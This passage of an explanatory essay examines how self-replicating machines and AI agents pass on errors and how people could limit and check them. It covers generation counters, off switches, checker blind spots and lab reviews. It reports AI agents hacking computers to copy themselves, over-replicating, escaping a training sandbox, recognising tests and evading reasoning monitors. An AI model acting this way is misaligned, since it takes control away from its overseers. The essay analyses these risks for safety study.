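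Ellery prefers removing a physical cell from the machine's tail to lowering a number in memory, because it is more robust. A single wrong bit can turn a stored 3 (00011) into 19 (10011), but a removed cell won't reappear by accident. However, this method protects only the parent's tail. The parent has to build its successor's tail from scratch and could make it too long. One extra cell allows one extra generation, which triples the final size of that branch.

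### How many machines the counter allows

If each machine builds r successors per generation and keeps working, the population after i generations is

P = (1 + r)^i

If each machine builds two successors per generation, there are 3¹³, or about 1.6 million, machines after 13 generations. Ellery describes this as a limit of 1.5 million. Reaching that size takes 20 or 21 generations if each machine builds one successor per generation, and a little over 10 if each builds three.

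For the 24 generations that Ellery proposes for exploring the galaxy, the formula gives 282 billion machines. He gets 424 billion because he uses a different formula, from his earlier paper with Eiben, that adds 3 + 9 + 27 and so on, up to 3²⁴.

| Generation | Machines that exist | Sum over generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 | 12 |
| 3 | 27 | 39 |
| 13 | 1.6 million | 2.4 million |
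| 24 | 282 billion | 424 billion |

The nine machines in the second generation include the three from the first, so adding 3 and 9 counts those three twice. Adding up all 24 generations this way gives 424 billion, which would be the number of successors ever built if each machine built three and then retired. But Ellery's machines keep working, and he says the first one builds 48 successors, two in each of the 24 generations. The right figure for his design is therefore 282 billion.

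The same mix-up explains why the paper with Eiben gives about 2 million machines after 13 generations and the later one gives 1.5 million.

### A counter that fails once in a million copies

Suppose one copy in a million has an error in the instruction to remove a cell, so that the new machine and all its descendants can reproduce without limit. In a population of 282 billion, an average of about 4.5 million machines will have the error and keep reproducing when the rest stop. If they keep tripling, after another ten generations there will be about as many of them as in the whole intended population. For a 99% chance of no failures at all, the counter could fail in at most one copy in 28 trillion.

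Error-correcting codes might achieve that for random copying errors, but they wouldn't help if the tool that removes the cells broke. That fault is less dangerous. The machine with the broken tool might build successors forever, but those successors would have working tools and limited tails, so the population wouldn't keep growing exponentially.

Ellery is most worried about the second counter, which has to reset after every two successors. If it jams, the machine keeps building without removing another cell. He calls this "exactly analogous" to cancer. Telomeres limit how many times a cell can divide, and most healthy cells don't make telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds them. But 85 to 90% of human tumours do, which lets their cells keep dividing. Most of the others lengthen their telomeres in a different way.

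Comparing a jammed second counter to telomerase is useful, but the two are not exactly alike. Telomerase restores the cell's tail, and the daughter cells inherit the ability to make telomerase. A jammed second counter doesn't restore the tail, so each successor still has a shorter one than its parent had at the start of the round. Even if every descendant inherits the jam, the line can't last more than 24 generations. The line can still become extremely large, because there is no limit on the number of successors in each generation. An error that stops the tails from shortening is closer to cancer.

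Ellery says the counter would be reliable if each machine built only one successor per generation, because the machine wouldn't need the second counter. That limit might not slow growth. If a machine builds two successors one at a time, and each generation waits until both are finished, 13 generations take as long as 26 builds. With one successor per generation, 21 generations take as long as 21 builds and produce about 2.1 million machines. For interstellar probes, the extra generations could add more time, because each one might also involve a long journey.

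As a last resort, Ellery would store a computer virus in the machine. If the machine started a third successor in the same round, the virus would activate and overwrite the machine's neural networks. He considered setting all their weights to zero, which would disconnect the artificial neurons in any circuits printed from them, but tiny metal whiskers can grow between metal parts and might reconnect the neurons. He prefers weights that make each network output only its own weights, so that it can't do anything useful. The virus must keep its own count, because it may never activate if it relies on the counter that has jammed.

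### Expiry dates and audit trails

The Foresight Institute also recommends programming a termination date into devices. This has to be a fixed date for the whole lineage. If each machine instead stops working five years after it is built, the population can still grow forever, as long as each machine makes more than one successor in that time.

A fixed expiry date limits how long machines can reproduce, but not how many they can build in that time. Suppose one machine and all its descendants will stop in 13 years, and each machine builds two successors per one-year generation. There will be 1.6 million machines at the end. If an error lets them reproduce twice as fast, there will be 26 generations and 2.5 trillion machines. A stopped clock is also dangerous, because the machine will never reach its expiry date. Requiring a recent time signal before each replication would solve this, but the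 machine would then also depend on a broadcast.

An audit trail records which machine built which, and with what instructions, so that people can trace a fault, but it doesn't stop anything by itself. If they find a fault in a machine from the fifth generation, they can use the record to see that by the 13th generation it and its descendants make up only 6,561 of the 1.6 million machines. They could recall those and leave the rest alone, provided that the fault began with that machine.

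The record has to be accurate, but a faulty machine might write the wrong serial number or nothing at all. It would be safer to keep the records outside the lineage and refuse supplies to any machine without a record.

### The Foresight guidelines

Many of these ideas came together in February 1999 at a workshop in Monterey, California, on machines that build things molecule by molecule. The Foresight Institute and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing organised it. The participants included Drexler, Merkle and Neil Jacobstein, who led much of the later work on the guidelines.

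The Foresight Institute published version 3.7 of its guidelines on molecular nanotechnology for open review in June 2000. The guidelines say that artificial replicators must not be able to reproduce in a natural, uncontrolled environment. They also discourage evolution in self-replicating manufacturing systems and call for error-free copying. They recommend making replicators depend on broadcast instructions and on artificial "vitamins" not found in nature, giving them expiry dates and audit trails, and routing control signals through the whole device so that its parts can't work separately.

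The guidelines were voluntary. They were meant to repeat the success of the US rules for research on recombinant DNA, which many privately funded laboratories had followed although they didn't have to. Later versions might use inspections, insurance requirements and legal penalties. But the guidelines also raised the concern that strict rules would drive research underground, since a ban that was 99.99% effective would leave the technology to the 0.01% who ignored it.

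Freitas and Merkle report that the nanotechnology company Zyvex was the first corporate supporter of the guidelines. Its support wasn't very independent, because both men worked there and had helped write them. They also report that Freeman Dyson thought the guidelines might be "a bit too cautious" but said that people could relax them later.

The guidelines came closest to influencing US law in 2003, when members of Congress used them in drafting an amendment to a nanotechnology bill. The version the House of Representatives passed called for a study of safety standards, including standards for self-replicating machines, but the final law called only for a study of whether molecular self-assembly was feasible for manufacturing.

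Jacobstein later turned the guidelines into scorecards on which researchers, companies and governments could rate themselves from 0 to 5. His 2006 draft recommends manufacturing without any *autonomous replicators*, machines that contain both the equipment and the instructions for building copies of themselves. He acknowledges that openly discussing long-term risks and regulation had made the guidelines harder to accept. The draft still leaves legal enforcement for the future.

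Some critics thought the guidelines focused on the wrong problem. According to Lewis (2009), the lawyer and entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt complained that nearly half the guidelines dealt with self-replication, even though they seemed to treat it as unnecessary and unlikely. She proposed giving an international organisation the exclusive right to make replicators. Lewis called escaped replicators a "red herring". He thought such machines were decades away, and that the behaviour of the intelligence controlling them would matter more than limits on their machinery.

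Lewis was right that no nanotechnology laboratory in 2009 was waiting for these rules. His second point is less convincing for inherited errors, because a broken counter is enough to make a machine reproduce too much, even if its controller behaves well.

### Whether people could still switch them off

According to the NASA study, people could probably control large factories, but control was less certain for machines weighing roughly 100 to 10,000 kilograms. The study warned that a large population of these machines might become almost physically impossible to control unless people limited its growth early.

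One suggestion was to build predator machines that would take the others apart. The study argued that people could add predators at a steady rate and still control an exponentially growing population, if destroying a machine was much faster than building one. People would have to start adding predators early enough. Suppose the machines double every month, people add ten predators a month, and each predator destroys 100 machines a month. A population of 1,000 will be gone in two months, but a population of 3,000 will grow to 22,000 in four months and keep growing. The predators would also need limits.

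The study's preferred approach was to build the limits into the machines from the start. For example, machines could stop reproducing when they became too crowded, or go to a central facility for disassembly.

It also considered the "unpluggability problem", which is whether a machine could find and disable its own off switch. The team concluded that it would need at least four abilities:

- forming new concepts
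- inspecting itself
- writing its own programs
- rebuilding or rewiring its own hardware, especially if the switch is a physical part

The team believed that a machine without any one of these probably couldn't work out how to prevent its own deactivation. They left whether the four are enough as an urgent question for research. Coding agents such as the Darwin Gödel Machine can already inspect and rewrite their own programs, so a switch that exists only in software an agent can edit offers little protection. A robot would find it much harder to rebuild its own hardware.

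Hiding the switch may not help, because a machine that can repair itself needs to understand its own parts and might also learn what the switch does. Leaving the switch out of the machine's stored description doesn't guarantee that it stays hidden either, since a machine can in principle reproduce by inspecting its own body.

A machine needs these four abilities to work out how to avoid deactivation, but one with a broken receiver can miss a stop signal and keep running without any of them.

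The 1980 study also pointed out that people might be unable to use a working off switch. It asked whether Americans could "unplug" all their computers or the Social Security Administration. If a city depended on self-replicating machines for its power, switching them off could do more harm than the fault.

### One limit or several

In discussing whether engineers could steer machines that learn and evolve, Ellery and Eiben write that "partial control is no control", and that it is more dangerous than no control because it creates an illusion. Taken literally, this would count against their own plan, which combines several incomplete safeguards. They compare these to the layers of air defence around a warship, where fighters, missiles and guns each have a chance to stop an attack. But they may have meant the remark to apply only to steering machines that learn and evolve, and not to supplies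 and counters.

If a counter meant to stop reproduction after the 24th generation fails once in a million copies, an average of 4.5 million machines keep reproducing past that point. Without a counter, all 282 billion do. The counter delays the same growth by about ten generations, which gives people time to respond.

The claim that an imperfect limit can make the situation worse is more convincing when applied to how people behave. Without a counter, engineers might build only a thousand machines and watch all of them. If they trust the counter, they might release machines that can multiply to 282 billion.

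Several limits can be much safer than one if they fail independently. If each of two limits fails once in a million copies, both will fail in the same copy about once in a trillion. In the population of 282 billion, the expected number of copies that escape control is 282,000 with one limit and 0.28 with two. A third limit reduces the expected number to about 0.0000003. Freitas and Merkle reason this way when they say that dozens of safeguards could make the risk of malfunction as low as engineers want.

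However, limits often share a weakness. Suppose one in every hundred failures disables all of them at once, perhaps because they use the same power supply or processor. Then all the limits would fail in one copy in 100 million, or about 2,800 copies in the whole population, however many limits each machine has. Ellery and Eiben's two supply switches have this problem to some extent. Withholding salt and withholding asteroid metals both stop machines from making motors, so a machine that salvaged working motors would partly escape both. Salt and a generation counter would make a better pair, because salvaging parts wouldn't reset the counter and a broken counter wouldn't supply salt.

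Inheritance also weakens the calculation, because the limits don't have to fail in the same copy. If one of two limits fails, the other still stops the machine on time, so nobody notices the fault and the machine's successors inherit it. By the 24th generation, an average of 4.5 million machines will have lost that limit. A one-in-a-million failure of the other would then leave a few machines with neither limit.

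## Checking a successor before it builds the next

People will notice a missing limit only if they look for it. It is easiest to fix before the machine reproduces, when only one machine needs repair. How hard it is to find depends on whether the machine is a copy or a new design.

### Copies and new designs

A copy should match its original exactly, so an inspector can check it without knowing what the machine is for. The inspector can compare the two machines' descriptions bit by bit, or compare cryptographic hashes of them, and any difference is an error.

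A new design is supposed to differ from the old one. If a robot lengthens the gripper finger in its successor's description from 80 mm to 90 mm, comparing the two designs will reveal the change but not whether it is an improvement. To judge that, the inspector needs a *specification*, a statement of what the machine has to do, such as "lift a full jar off a shelf without dropping it". The inspector can then test the machine against the specification or try to prove that the machine meets it.

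Tests can miss rare faults because they cover only the situations that somebody tries. If a fault shows up in one situation out of 10,000, the machine has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 random tests. An engineer who wants to be 95% sure that the failure rate is below one in 10,000 needs about 30,000 random tests in a row without a failure.

A proof can cover every situation, but only in a mathematical model of the machine. Suppose an engineer proves that the control program always stops the gripper from tightening before its force sensor reads 20 newtons. If the sensor shows half the real force, the gripper can still squeeze with almost 40 newtons, even though the proof is correct.

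Neither method finds a mistake in the specification. A gripper that crushes every jar it lifts meets the one above.

When machines only copy themselves, the first design needs a difficult check, but each copy can then be checked easily by comparing it with that design. If the machines redesign their successors, the difficult check has to be repeated in every generation.

### How many faults get through

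Suppose each new design has a 10% chance of containing a new fault, and the check catches 99% of faults. The chance that a fault gets through in any one generation is 0.1 × 0.01, or one in 1,000. Over 100 generations, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 10%

That's a decent result for a hundred redesigns, but it depends on the check being equally likely to catch every fault. Real checks can miss some kinds of faults entirely. If an inspector tests robots only on dry floors, more tests won't reveal that they slip on wet ones.

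Suppose a tenth of all faults fall in a blind spot, and the check still catches 99% of the rest. The chance of missing a fault is now 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 10.9%. Over 100 generations, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.109)^100 ≈ 67%

| Check | Chance of missing a fault | Chance that at least one gets through in 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| One checker, no blind spot | 1% | 10% |
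| One checker with a blind spot | 10.9% | 67% |
| Two checkers with the same blind spot | 10.0% | 63% |
| Two checkers with separate blind spots | 0.2% | 2% |

Adding a second checker with the same blind spot hardly helps, and neither does making one checker 100 times better at finding the faults it already looks for. Either change leaves the risk at 63%. Adding a second checker that is no better than the first but has a different blind spot lowers the risk to 2%.

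Repeating the check in each generation helps catch faults that an earlier check missed by chance. If the inspector tests the whole machine and not only the latest changes, a fault that got through once has a 99% chance of being caught by the next test. But a fault that the inspector cannot detect will pass every time. After 100 generations, the lineage will have about one undetectable fault on average, and probably no others.

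A designer can also get a faulty design past a check by submitting many slightly different versions of it. If each version has a 1% chance of passing, and the designer submits 50 without removing the fault, there's about a 40% chance that at least one passes. Inspectors should therefore count the rejected versions and find out why each one failed.

### Checkers that come from the lineage

If a lineage of robots builds its own checker, the checker is likely to miss the same errors the robots do. A robot that uses its bent arm as a ruler will measure its successor's equally bent arm as straight. A design program that overestimates the grip of plastic wheels will leave off the tyres and also write a test in which plastic wheels grip well.

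The checker can also deteriorate along with the machines. Suppose each generation introduces an average of 0.1 new faults and builds the checker for the next, and the share of faults the checker misses starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point per generation. Over 100 generations, an average of about five faults will get through, compared with 0.1 if the miss rate stays at 1%. The hundredth checker will catch nothing. Judged only by the checkers' reports, the machines might seem to be improving, because a worse checker reports fewer faults.

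An external reference can have blind spots too, but it doesn't get worse when the lineage does, and there is no particular reason for its blind spots to match the lineage's mistakes. The second advantage depends on who built the reference and with what tools. An outside laboratory that uses the lineage's own simulator isn't truly independent, because any errors in the simulator also affect the laboratory's tests.

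### Comparing independently built compilers

A compiler that adds a hidden fault to each new version of itself is hard to inspect, because its source code contains no sign of the fault. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, showed how to detect such a fault with a second compiler from outside the lineage.

Call the suspect compiler A and the outside one B. A's makers built A by having it compile its own source code. The check has three steps:

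1. B compiles A's source code. The result, A1, should do the same job as A, but its file won't match A's. B chooses different machine instructions for the same source code, much as two translators choose different words.
2. A1 compiles A's source code again, which produces A2.
3. The inspector compares A2 with A, bit by bit.

If A has no hidden fault, A and A1 follow the same source code and so translate any program in the same way, even though different compilers built them. A2 should then be identical to A. If A contains a hidden fault that it adds to its successors, A2 won't have it and the two files will differ, unless B happens to add the same fault.

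B can be slow and have faults of its own, as long as they don't affect how it translates A's source code. Wheeler formally proved that the method works under stated assumptions and tried it on four compilers. One was a small compiler with a deliberately planted fault, which the comparison exposed. Another was GCC, a large, widely used compiler.

A match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source code. If the source code contains a design fault, both files will contain it. A mismatch can be harmless, for instance if a compiler writes the current time into every file it makes.

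Engineers could check for inherited construction errors in a similar way. Someone outside the lineage builds a robot from the same description, that robot builds an arm, and an inspector compares the arm with one from the lineage. If robots in the lineage have been building bent arms because their own arms are bent, the two will differ. Metal parts never match exactly, so the inspector would have to decide how much difference is acceptable.

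The method is much harder to apply to AI models. If two teams train a model on the same data but from different random starting weights, they get different files, and neither is wrong.

### Trusting a successor that nobody can predict

A machine that designs a more intelligent successor can't list the successor's future decisions and check each one, so it has to approve the way the successor makes them. Similarly, if you could predict every move of a chess program that beats you, you could play as well as it does. You can still expect the program to win because you know something about how it chooses its moves.

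Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied a strict version of this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Suppose a machine acts only when it can prove the action is safe. Its proofs use a formal system T, a fixed set of axioms and rules of logic that includes ordinary arithmetic. The machine's next task is to build a successor that follows the same rule and also uses T.

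The parent cannot prove in T that whatever T proves is true, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. This prevents the parent from using the obvious argument for approving the successor, since it must be able to prove every step of that argument in T. The argument is that the successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe, and whatever T proves is true, so the successor's actions will be safe.

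**Löb's theorem.** If T proves the statement "if T proves P, then P", then T already proves P.

The proof is short if you accept Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. (A system is consistent if it never proves a contradiction.)

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P".
2. Add the assumption that P is false to T, and call the larger system T′. In T′, it follows that T doesn't prove P.
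3. T′ contains a contradiction exactly when T proves P. So in proving that T doesn't prove P, T′ has proved its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's result, T′ must then be inconsistent, which means that T proves P.

Let P be "opening this valve is safe". The parent can prove "if T proves that opening the valve is safe, then it is safe" only if it can already prove that opening the valve is safe. It would have to prove the safety of every action the successor might take, so there would be no point in building a successor that can work out things its parent can't. If T proved the general statement that every action it proves safe is safe, it would also prove that every dangerous action is safe.

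### A chain of weaker systems

The parent can approve a successor that uses a weaker system than its own. In one chain of such systems, T0 is ordinary arithmetic, T1 is T0 plus the principle that whatever T0 proves is true, T2 is T1 plus the same principle about T1, and so on. A machine that uses T3 can approve a successor that uses T2, which can approve one that uses T1, which can approve one that uses T0. The machine that uses T0 has no weaker system in the chain to give a successor.

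A founder that starts with T100 can have 100 approved generations. This limit is rather like the one set by Ellery's generation counter, except that it is unintended. The successors were also meant to be improvements, but they can prove less than their parents.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found ways around parts of the problem. In one, all the machines use the same system, which has a symbol for the number of steps of trust that remain. No machine can work out the number, so none ever sees it reach zero. However, the guarantee is weaker because it covers only that unknown number of steps.

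Removing the obstacle completely could cause a different failure, which Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares discuss in *Vingean Reflection* (2015). Suppose a machine has to ensure that someone eventually presses a button, with no deadline. It proves that its successor will ensure this, so it leaves the button alone. If each successor can reason the same way about the next, every machine puts the job off and nobody ever presses the button. A chain that gets weaker at each step avoids this, because the last machine can't pass the job on. Fallenstein and Soares regarded the known solutions as partial.

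People could order the machine to accept any successor that uses T and follows the same rule. They presumably trust T already, since they gave it to the first machine. This avoids the theorem because the machine no longer needs a proof that T is reliable. But if they were wrong about T, every generation would inherit the mistake, and no successor could switch to a better system without asking people.

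### Real systems don't choose by proof

Today's AI models and their developers don't prove that an action is safe before the model takes it. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, uses tests because proofs were impractical. Löb's theorem doesn't apply when a successor is accepted for passing 500 tests. The theorem shows that one kind of machine can't prove its successor is safe, which doesn't mean the successor will be unsafe.

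In 2013, Stuart Armstrong observed that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he didn't show that such agents would trust their successors. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) takes up his observation and sketches some first results showing such trust for agents that choose whatever has the best expected outcome.

Probabilistic trust still declines over many generations. If each machine is right to be 99.9% confident in its successor, and the risks are independent, there is about a 90% chance that the first 100 successors are all trustworthy. For a program to have a 99% chance of rewriting itself a billion times without a bad rewrite, the risk per rewrite would have to be below about one in 100 billion. Testing can't establish a risk that low, so a machine that changes itself that often may still need proofs.

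I think the objection is correct about current systems, and the obstacle matters mainly for hypothetical ones.

An inconsistent formal system can prove any statement, including that it is reliable, so a system's proof of its own reliability is poor evidence. Likewise, an AI model's approval of a successor that reasons in the same way is poor evidence that the successor is reliable.

### Human approval between generations

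People can decide whether a successor may build the next robot instead of leaving that to its parent, but they can't check every copy. At one hour per robot, checking 1.6 million robots would take one person about 800 working years. It makes more sense for people to approve each new design and let machines compare the copies with it.

In March 2024, researchers from China and the West met in Beijing and proposed "red lines" that AI should never cross. The signatories included the leading computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'*. Under the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), AI should never reproduce or upgrade itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The rule covers both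 exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability.

Requiring assistance makes the rule stricter. A person has to act before the next generation can exist, as people would by shipping parts to a lunar factory, so a careless "yes" isn't enough. But it's hard to say what counts as approval. A person who starts the Darwin Gödel Machine makes one decision, and the system then produces 80 new agents. The rule doesn't specify whether that decision approves all 80.

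### OpenAI's reviews

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages for a model: research, use by employees, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The review before employee use matters most for inherited errors, because employees may use the model to build its successor.

During research, OpenAI keeps its most advanced models off the live internet and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. This probably finds many weaknesses, but the attacking models come from the same company as the models they test and may miss the same flaws. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that on September 20, 2026, a research model in training got limited internet access through an earlier version of the barrier, because the system that looks up internet addresses was set up incorrectly. OpenAI then stopped training and testing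 its most capable models for 11 days.

The company also wants a *safety case* for each major training run, meaning a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that such arguments are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. He expects that strong pressure to continue will lead reviewers to approve dangerous work.

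Tests also become less informative if a model can tell when it is being tested. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's results showing that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning. It is also the first model OpenAI has released that meets the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model behaves worse elsewhere, but if it does, its test results won't show how it behaves in ordinary use.

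Outside inspectors could help with this. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz praises the choice of inspectors but says their access falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Apollo's team of six will spend four months checking, among other things, whether training rewarded models for undermining their developers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable. The inspectors' checks are closer to an external reference than OpenAI's tests of its own models, although the inspectors still depend on OpenAI for access.

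### A wait of 60 to 90 days

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a law for the companies with the most advanced AI models. Part of the law concerns *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI models to improve the next generation of models. In the extreme case, a model would build its successor, which would build its own successor, with no human involvement or understanding. Amodei thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon, and that no company should allow it.

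Amodei proposes requiring AI companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to make future models more capable. A government agency could extend the wait. Safety work would be exempt, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. A total ban would be hard to define because companies already use models for routine work such as writing code that filters training data. Anthropic has started with a voluntary 14-day wait, which Amodei describes as an experiment.

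A wait helps only if people use the time to find faults. Suppose each day of testing has a 2% chance of revealing a fault. The chance of finding it is about 25% in 14 days, 70% in 60 days and 84% in 90 days. By this measure, the longer wait is much better than Anthropic's current one. If the tests cannot detect a fault, the chance is zero however long the wait.

Several critics consider the proposal far too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports waiting periods but estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. The estimate is very uncertain and generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit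 CivAI as saying that the proposals would still let the industry get "dangerously close to the line".

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, criticizes the 14-day wait in particular. If six more generations lead to a model that Anthropic can't stop, six 14-day waits add only 84 days. By the same calculation, waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, far more than Lifland's estimate. Häggström and Lifland measure the delay to different events, but Häggström's calculation also assumes that all progress stops during a wait, when in practice researchers could continue working with the previous model.

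The exemption for safety work creates another difficulty. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that under the voluntary rule, Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work and which as improving capabilities. Some research does both. For example, a better method for finding mistakes in a model's code could make the next model safer and more capable.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objects that the rules would cost too much. He calls the plan "regulatory capture" because big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while companies with many small custom models can't (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Amodei's plan would apply only to frontier companies, which answers much of this objection. But a smaller company could then let a model rewrite its own agent program, generation after generation, without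 any required wait.

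## Whether an inherited error could lead to catastrophe

So far, no inherited machine error has caused a catastrophe. The argument that one could has five premises:

1. Machines come to reproduce, or to design their successors, with little human help.
2. A harmful change arises in a lineage, and successors inherit it.
3. The changed machines still work, and they spread.
4. People notice too late or can't stop them.
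5. The harm is catastrophic, such as millions of deaths or a permanent loss of control over something people can't live without.

All five can apply to both robots and software. Reproducing is much harder for robots, but they have more ways to do physical harm.

### Grey goo

The best-known version of the argument is about robots too small to see. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler warned that artificial "bacteria" able to eat almost anything could spread on the wind and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". He wrote that a simple laboratory accident could start this scenario, which people came to call "grey goo".

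*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) brought the warning to a much wider audience. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, grouped nanotechnology with robotics and genetic engineering because all three could produce things that copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes only once, one robot can become many. Joy had worked on computer networks for most of 25 years and thought runaway copying there could at worst take down a network, but he expected it to do much more damage in the physical world. He also thought individuals or small groups could cause a disaster, by accident or on purpose, because they would need only knowledge, not rare materials or large facilities.

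Neither warning depends much on inherited errors. Drexler's "bacteria" could eat living things from the start, so the accident would be releasing them. To cause a similar disaster, an inherited error would have to turn a machine that people had some reason to build into something equally dangerous.

### Would anyone build machines that reproduce alone?

The main reason to build such robots is growth. Freitas and Merkle quote a 1972 lecture in which Freeman Dyson imagined a single "egg" machine whose descendants could build cities and power stations, and help rich and poor countries grow so fast that economic limits would hardly matter. Dyson expected people to stay in control but warned that unwise use could quickly lead to ecological disaster.

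Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004) that manufacturers don't need free-living replicators, because a factory with its machinery fixed in place can do the same work more simply and efficiently. Such a factory can make another factory, so production can still grow exponentially, but it can't move around or feed on its surroundings. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler complained that fear of runaway machines had diverted attention from more serious issues, such as strategic competition between countries. He later blamed a misreading of his 1986 book for making the subject taboo in the United States for a decade, which is a little unfair to his readers, since the book did warn of a laboratory accident.

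The 2004 argument is convincing for factories on Earth, where people can deliver supplies. It's weaker for the Moon or other stars, where much of the reason to use replicators is to avoid deliveries. Someone could also still build a replicator that manufacturers have no use for. *The Next Evolution*, a chapter on the history and future of self-replicators, says that nobody has yet built the large self-reproducing machines that early writers imagined, so the first premise is still false for robots.

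### AI agents that copy themselves

Software is much closer to replicating itself, because a program doesn't have to make its own hardware. An AI agent would still have to get hold of a model's weights, find a suitable computer, start a copy and keep it running. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues built *RepliBench* at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) to test these abilities. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the tests, while by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The models were better at getting money and computing power than at starting copies and keeping them running. AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in the real world.

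Other researchers have tested the whole process at once. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reported successful self-replication, which earlier evaluations had not found. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities, had agents break into other computers and set up working copies of themselves there. The best success rate rose from 6% to 81% within a year, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*.

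The 81% comes from a test in which the researchers told the agents to replicate and pointed them at computers with deliberately weak security. Claude Opus 4.6, the model with that score, couldn't reach its own weights and installed a different model, Qwen, so this wasn't strictly self-replication. But a Qwen model did copy itself, and in one run it left working copies in four countries.

Palisade also calculated that, with an unlimited supply of equally weak targets, one agent would become 13,000 in twelve hours, doubling about every 53 minutes. The researchers call this an upper limit because a real agent would have to find vulnerable computers powerful enough to run it.

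*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents would copy themselves without instructions, which the evidence above does not show. It gave 21 models jobs such as keeping a busy online service fast, where adding copies was a sensible solution. More than half of the models tended to make too many. In one test, Qwen-2.5-72b averaged 6.6 copies, while Claude Sonnet 4 averaged two and finished the job every time. Both could replicate in every trial, so the ability to replicate is a poor measure of risk on its own.

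Zhang and colleagues call the excess replication "uncontrolled", but it consisted of a few unnecessary copies on a system the models were supposed to manage. That resembles the Morris worm's excess copying more than an escape. The first premise is therefore partly true for software in the laboratory, though people still set up the conditions and start the process.

### A harmful change that successors inherit

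This is the best supported of the five premises, at least for software. The Morris worm copied its faults along with its code, and language models can pass on traits through training data. For robots, the evidence comes mostly from simulations, models and comparisons with cells.

It's much less certain that an accidental change would be dangerous. Random copying errors are unlikely to cause harm because good error-correcting codes can remove nearly all of them. A design fault or a trait acquired in training is more likely to do so, and either can be present from the first machine.

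Known faults can also be hard to get rid of. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreated reported accidents involving AI agents and tested agents based on five current models in the same situations. The agents still made the reported mistake in 18 to 33% of runs. This doesn't show that one model inherited the mistake from another, since each could have made it independently. A warning that named the hazard and its consequence reduced the harm for all five models, so at least some of these faults are fairly easy to work around once people know about them.

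### Could the changed machines spread?

*The Next Evolution* points out that no machine can reproduce without relying on its surroundings. If the surroundings provide a lot, the machine can be simple, but it can reproduce only there. A machine that can reproduce in many places has to do more of the work itself, so it has to be more complicated.

A factory machine could not easily turn into grey goo by accident. Suppose a tiny factory runs on purified acetylene from pressurised canisters. To live on wood instead, it would have to find the wood, take it apart, sort the elements and get energy from them. Robert Freitas thought that machines able to eat living things would require a long, deliberate effort, and in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000) he called them "highly unlikely to arise solely by accident". Most engineered machines are also too brittle to gain such abilities by chance.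 If an error removed a limit on the factory's reproduction, the factory could still spread only as far as its supplies allowed.

A program can spread much more easily than a physical robot because millions of connected computers already run similar software. If it can copy itself onto one, it may be able to use many others. Large AI models can run on fewer computers. An expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that one model in Palisade's tests had a file of about 119 gigabytes, and that few ordinary office computers could run a model that size.

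People can also spread a fault. If a company sells a million robots of a faulty design, the fault reaches a million places without any robot reproducing. Sales can spread the design even if it doesn't copy itself faster than its competitors.

### Would people notice in time?

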